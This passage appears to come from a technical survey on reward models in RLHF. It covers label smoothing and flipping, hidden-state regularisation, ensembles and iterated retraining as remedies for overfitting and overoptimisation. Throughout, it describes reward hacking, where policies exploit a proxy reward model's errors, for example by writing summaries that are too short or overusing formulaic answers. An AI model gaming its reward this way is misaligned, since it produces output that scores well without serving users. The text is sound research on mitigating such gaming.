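Each epoch first trains the model's parameters θ on the current labels, then moves each label a fraction γ of the way towards the probability that the model now assigns to it. The team used γ = 0.7. If the model gives a recorded choice a probability of only 0.3, its label drops from 1 to 0.51 after one epoch. If the prediction stays the same, the label drops to 0.36 after two epochs and so favours the other response.

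The method depends on how fast the scores move relative to the labels. Where many comparisons agree, the scores move quickly, and the model learns the preference before the labels soften. Where there is only one comparison, the label softens first. In the three-option example, suppose option 3 won its only comparison, both updates use small steps, and γ is ten times the rate at which a single comparison moves a score. Option 1 then ends up 0.97 ahead of option 2, close to the true gap of 1, and 0.40 ahead of option 3, despite losing to it.

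If the labels soften too fast, the method causes underfitting. Making γ a thousand times larger in this example shrinks the gap between options 1 and 2 to 0.04. Zhu and colleagues prove that the scores of all options would become equal if the process ran to convergence, but they assume that all comparisons of a pair share one label, whichever option won. Under the two rules above, a label stops changing once it equals the model's prediction. The gradient is then zero whatever the scores are, so the gaps shrink but don't have to vanish.

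The main experiment used the relabelled helpfulness and harmlessness data, on which ordinary reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters had overfitted after one or two epochs. With smoothed labels, the test loss fell and then levelled off. The researchers then used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each method. This selection makes early stopping the baseline, which is the right comparison. The true reward, measured by the 6-billion-parameter labelling model, fell after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two reward models differed little in loss or accuracy, but the policies still differed clearly in true reward.

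The team restored the best checkpoint at the end of every epoch, which removes some increases in test loss and makes the decline look a little smoother than it should. They found this helpful because a bad round of label updates could damage the model. The labels also came from a model that follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when human annotators make systematic errors.

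### Correcting doubtful labels

A developer can look for the wrong labels instead of softening all of them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on the same 7-billion-parameter base and the same helpfulness and harmlessness data, changing only the order of the comparisons. For each comparison, it subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training labels, meaning that the models on average favoured the response the annotator had rejected.

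To check whether this average identifies wrong labels, the researchers sorted the validation comparisons by it, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% in the group around zero and 16.4% in the group with the most negative gaps. A reward model trained only on the tenth of the data with the most negative gaps did worse than chance on the validation set. After the researchers flipped those labels, the model learned something useful from the same comparisons.

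The team tested two treatments for doubtful labels. *Flipping* reverses the label when the average gap is negative. *Label smoothing* replaces the log loss with

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\text{gap}) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\text{gap})$$

where ε is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. Unlike the ordinary log loss, this has a minimum for a single comparison, at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1.

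Smoothing also helped with the easiest tenth of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these alone soon reached a training loss near zero while its validation loss rose, which the researchers attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Smoothing the labels kept the training loss above zero and significantly improved validation performance.

They also combined these treatments with a *margin*, an idea from Meta's Llama 2 models, whose reward loss was

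$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

The margin is larger for pairs where annotators expressed a stronger preference, though Wang, Zheng and colleagues set it using the average reward gap from their ten models instead. A margin trains the reward model to produce wider gaps, but an overconfident model's gaps are already too wide. For example, if the better response wins 73% of the time, a fixed margin of 1 moves the best-fitting gap from 1 to about 1.65. A margin can carry useful information about the strength of preferences, but it doesn't prevent memorisation. In the team's experiments, the ordinary model and the one with only a margin both peaked at around 4,500 steps on the original validation set and then declined, while the models with flipped or smoothed labels stayed stable.

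However, at their peak the first two models were more accurate on that validation set than the corrected ones. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to noise, since the validation labels are noisy too, but random mistakes in one set of labels can't help predict random mistakes in another. The two models must have learned something that the training and validation labels share, such as a real tendency of the annotators that GPT-4 doesn't have. Flipping labels may therefore remove some preferences along with the errors. On GPT-4's labels, the corrected models were more stable and did better overall.

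Correcting the labels also seemed to help the policy. The team ran PPO without a KL penalty. Late in training, the policies trained with uncorrected labels drifted from their starting point rapidly and erratically, while those trained with corrected labels drifted steadily. GPT-4 clearly preferred the corrected-label policies' answers on harmful prompts, but only slightly preferred them on helpful ones. Human judges would have provided stronger evidence, because GPT-4's judgement was also the test of which labels were wrong.

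Besides requiring ten extra training runs, flipping labels can discard useful information, because a label that disagrees with the majority is evidence that the preference is weak. Reversing every such label makes the comparisons unanimous, so the score gaps can again grow without limit. A developer who flips labels should still stop early or recalibrate the scores on unflipped comparisons.

### Preserving what the language model knows

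A reward model starts from a language model whose hidden states, the internal representations of a text, already contain a great deal of general knowledge. Training a new, randomly initialised scoring layer on top can distort them. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original text-generating layer next to the new one and train both on the same hidden states:

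$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

In the simplest version, the second term rewards the model for assigning high probability to the text of the preferred response. A representation that only helps recognise individual training pairs would make that text harder to generate. The method needs only one reward model and no additional data.

The table compares it with other remedies, all applied to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The figures are accuracies on held-out comparisons from the training source and on HHH-Alignment, a separate dataset about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

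| Method | Same source, 40,000 pairs | HHH, 40,000 pairs | Same source, 400,000 pairs | HHH, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| Base model frozen, only the scoring layers trained | 63.9% | 68.6% | 63.8% | 66.4% |
| Margin | 69.6% | 69.8% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Label smoothing | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 76.8% |
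| Text-generation loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.2% | 79.8% |

The text-generation loss improved accuracy by 1 to 3 points on comparisons from the same source as the training data and by 6 to 8 points on HHH-Alignment. Most of its benefit therefore seems to come from scoring unfamiliar text more accurately rather than memorising less. It also helped more when there were fewer comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it raised the RewardBench average from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000 training pairs and from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000.

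Label smoothing and margins gave inconsistent results in these tests. With 40,000 pairs, smoothing raised the Mistral model's RewardBench average by 3.9 points and lowered the Gemma model's by 3.4, while adding a margin had roughly the opposite effect. This contradicts the advice of Wang, Zheng and colleagues that a margin almost always helps. Their smoothing targeted doubtful labels, whereas smoothing every label treats reliable ones as doubtful too.

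Yang and colleagues also tested the reward models under optimisation, using 20,000 comparisons and a gold model in place of people. In best-of-n selection with n up to 405, the regularised 7-billion-parameter reward model reached a gold reward of about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary one. Under PPO, the gold reward fell early with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the regularised ones. After the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels, policies trained with regularised reward models still peaked at a gold reward above 1.0 and didn't decline much. They tested no model above 10 billion parameters in these experiments.

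### Ensembles and conservative scoring

Any trained reward model still contains errors. An *ensemble* of several reward models can reduce the harm if they make different ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, compares three ways to combine the scores. The simplest takes their mean. *Worst-case optimisation* takes the lowest score. *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

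$$r = \text{mean} - \lambda \cdot \text{variance}$$

Suppose five reward models score a meaningless response at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6.0, and all score a decent response at 1.5. The meaningless response has the higher mean score (2.04 against 1.5), but the decent one has the higher minimum (1.5 against 0.9) and the higher uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 (1.5 against 0.07).

The experiments used five 44-million-parameter reward models, trained on identical data with different random seeds, and a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. In the noisy version, 25% of the labels were wrong. The two conservative methods showed no overoptimisation with best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500. With clean labels, the final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single models, and with noisy labels it was up to about 75% higher. (The paper's abstract gives the improvement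 as up to 70%.) Taking the mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

These percentages compare the methods at the largest n, where the single models were already past their peak. A developer who stopped at the peak would gain less from an ensemble. Each reward model also trained for five epochs, which makes it more likely to memorise the wrong labels, so stopping training earlier might have provided part of the same benefit.

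With PPO, conservative scoring reduced overoptimisation on its own and eliminated it when combined with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gold reward. Four reward models did about as well as five and clearly better than three. The benefit persisted when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy.

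Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles help less when their members share errors. They pre-trained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 1 point or less. Yet two reward models with different pre-training seeds ranked different responses highest out of 16 more than half of the time, on both summaries and helpfulness prompts. Reward models that shared a pre-training run gave overly high scores to each other's top-ranked responses.

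Ensembles of separately pre-trained reward models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single models. But even the more varied ensembles rewarded some of the same faults. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained for helpfulness overused a formulaic answer format.

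Averaging reward models can only remove errors that differ between them. In the earlier example, best-of-1,000 selection with one reward model gives a gold reward of 2.3. Selecting by the mean score of five models raises this to 3.0 if their errors are independent and to 2.6 if half of the error variance is common to all five. If the errors are identical, the gold reward stays at 2.3.

The difference in labels probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the gold model, so any bias in those labels counted as correct, and their simulation couldn't reveal the main errors that ensembles fail to remove. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences about summaries and helpfulness, and every ensemble member can learn the same bias from these.

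The same study also found that using the lowest score across the models worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus a standard deviation. Taking a minimum or a median makes sense only if the models share a zero point for each prompt, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves arbitrary. The study therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores towards zero.

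Five reward models cost about five times as much to train and run as one, and pre-training each one separately costs far more. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper designs in which the models share most of their weights, or in which developers average the weights of several models into one. In one comparison it cites, small sets of added weights worked better against reward hacking than separate final layers. However, models that share weights are more likely to make the same errors.

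### Retraining on the new policy's responses

None of these remedies supplies labels for responses annotators have never judged. For Model C, the most direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. Importance weighting is meant to provide the same benefit using the old labels.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, a gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at large divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Most of the methods tested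 gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but using only the latest 1,000, or a mixed sample of the same size, also gave much better results than the first round. The improvement in those two cases must have come from which responses the gold model had labelled, because the amount of data was the same. The extra gain from keeping all the data is harder to interpret, because the reward model then had four times as many comparisons. A reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy would separate the two effects, but the experiment doesn't include one.

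The policy also did best when it restarted from the original fine-tuned model in every round. When each round continued from the previous policy, the damage from early overoptimisation persisted, and the average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting discards earlier policy training, but the improved reward model is then used to train a policy that hasn't learned to exploit the old one.

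Retraining the reward model in successive rounds requires repeated labelling and policy training. If each round uses all the data collected so far, reward model training also takes more compute each time, so four rounds take ten times as much training as the first round, instead of four times. Averaging the scores or weights of the reward models from successive rounds didn't improve on using the latest one. At the larger reward model size, both the mean and worst-case ensembles came close to the results from keeping all the data.

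Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried to adapt the reward model without new labels. Before each training step, their method, MetaRM, temporarily shifts the model's parameters to spread out its scores for the new policy's responses. It then calculates the ordinary gradient on the old comparisons using the shifted parameters, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours updates from the old data that also help the model separate the new responses.

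| Round | Harmlessness, human wins against the starting policy | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

Results again stopped improving after three or four rounds. This method can increase low reward variance, but the reward model may rank the new responses incorrectly because no one has labelled them. Labelling the new responses is safer when the reward model has become unreliable on them.

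### Adding capacity, data or a richer output

A reward model that underfits needs more training data or more capacity. In the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, increasing the T5 reward models from 220 million to 3 billion parameters raised average accuracy from 65.8% to 71.4% on summaries and from 66.7% to 69.2% on helpfulness. A still larger model reached 79.5% and 71.5%, although it came from a different pre-training run. As in earlier work, size mattered much more for summaries than for helpfulness. A larger reward model also uses more compute during policy training, because it has to score every response.

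Yang and colleagues' results show why a developer should find out what limits the model before buying labels. Ten times as many comparisons raised the ordinary Gemma model's accuracy on the same source from 68.8% to 72.1%, or about 1 point per doubling. The frozen model gained nothing, evidently because its scoring layers had learned all they could from fixed hidden states. Unfreezing its weights raised accuracy by 8 points with the same 400,000 comparisons.

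More comparisons help most if they cover what the data lacks. If 1% of the data concerns harmful responses, collecting 10,000 more pairs in the same proportions adds only 100 such pairs. A developer could collect 1,000 pairs about harmful responses for a tenth of the labelling cost. This would also give these pairs more weight in the loss, which is desirable if misjudging harmful responses does more damage than their frequency suggests.

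If a single score per response can't represent the preferences, a larger reward model or more data won't be enough. The general preference model described earlier can represent cyclic preferences, but its score for a response depends on the alternative, so the policy has to be trained against a set of opponents instead of a fixed target. If the labels conflict because annotators belong to different groups, it may be simpler to give the reward model the annotator's group as an input. The developer then has to record who gave each label and decide whose preferences the policy should follow.

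### Remedies that make underfitting worse

Early stopping, strong weight penalties and frozen weights all limit how much a reward model can learn, so they make an underfitted model worse. The frozen Gemma model, for example, is 8 points less accurate than the ordinary model. Its accuracy barely differs between 40,000 and 400,000 pairs, which could be mistaken for protection against overfitting.

Smoothing all labels is less obviously harmful because it can leave accuracy unchanged. With ε = 0.1 and enough data, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.78 and a true gap of 3 shrinks to 1.83, so larger gaps shrink more. In the earlier safety example, the policy optimised with the smoothed gap would comply with dangerous requests 0.6% of the time instead of 0.06%, even though the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

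Flipping labels is riskier if the voting models are underfitted. Early in training, reward models often score the longer response higher even where annotators chose the shorter one. A vote among ten such models would mark these labels as wrong, and flipping them would add to the data a bias towards length that further training might have corrected. A person should therefore check a sample of the suspect labels, especially for rare kinds of prompt, before a developer flips the rest.

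Conservative scoring can hide a distinction that only some of the reward models have learned, and it doesn't change what any of them learn. If only one model in five gives an unusually good answer a high score, taking the lowest score discards that result. The uncertainty penalty may even rank that answer below an ordinary one.

### Comparisons at equal cost

The experiments above don't give every remedy the same budget. Yang and colleagues come closest, because all the methods in their tables use the same comparisons. But their ensemble requires about three times as much reward model training as a single model, and their tables don't include a larger single model with the same total amount of training. The single model with a text-generation loss still beat the ensemble by 3 to 6.5 points on HHH-Alignment, so equalising the budgets would probably widen that lead. On a test of multi-turn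 conversations, the ensemble was 0.3 points ahead with 400,000 pairs.

The other experiments are less conclusive. Coste and colleagues show that an ensemble of five reward models does better than a single model the size of one member, but not that an ensemble is the best use of five times the computation. Wolf and colleagues compare ways to reuse data across rounds, but their best method trains on more comparisons than the alternatives. The labels used for new rounds could instead have been repeat labels on old pairs, which would reduce noise without correcting distribution shift.

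A useful test would fix the number of labels and the total computation, then apply each remedy to one reward model that has memorised its labels and another that has underfitted. It would include an early-stopped model and a larger single model as baselines, and compare the resulting policies at several strengths of optimisation. The best remedy would probably differ between the two reward models, so averaging the results over both could hide that difference.
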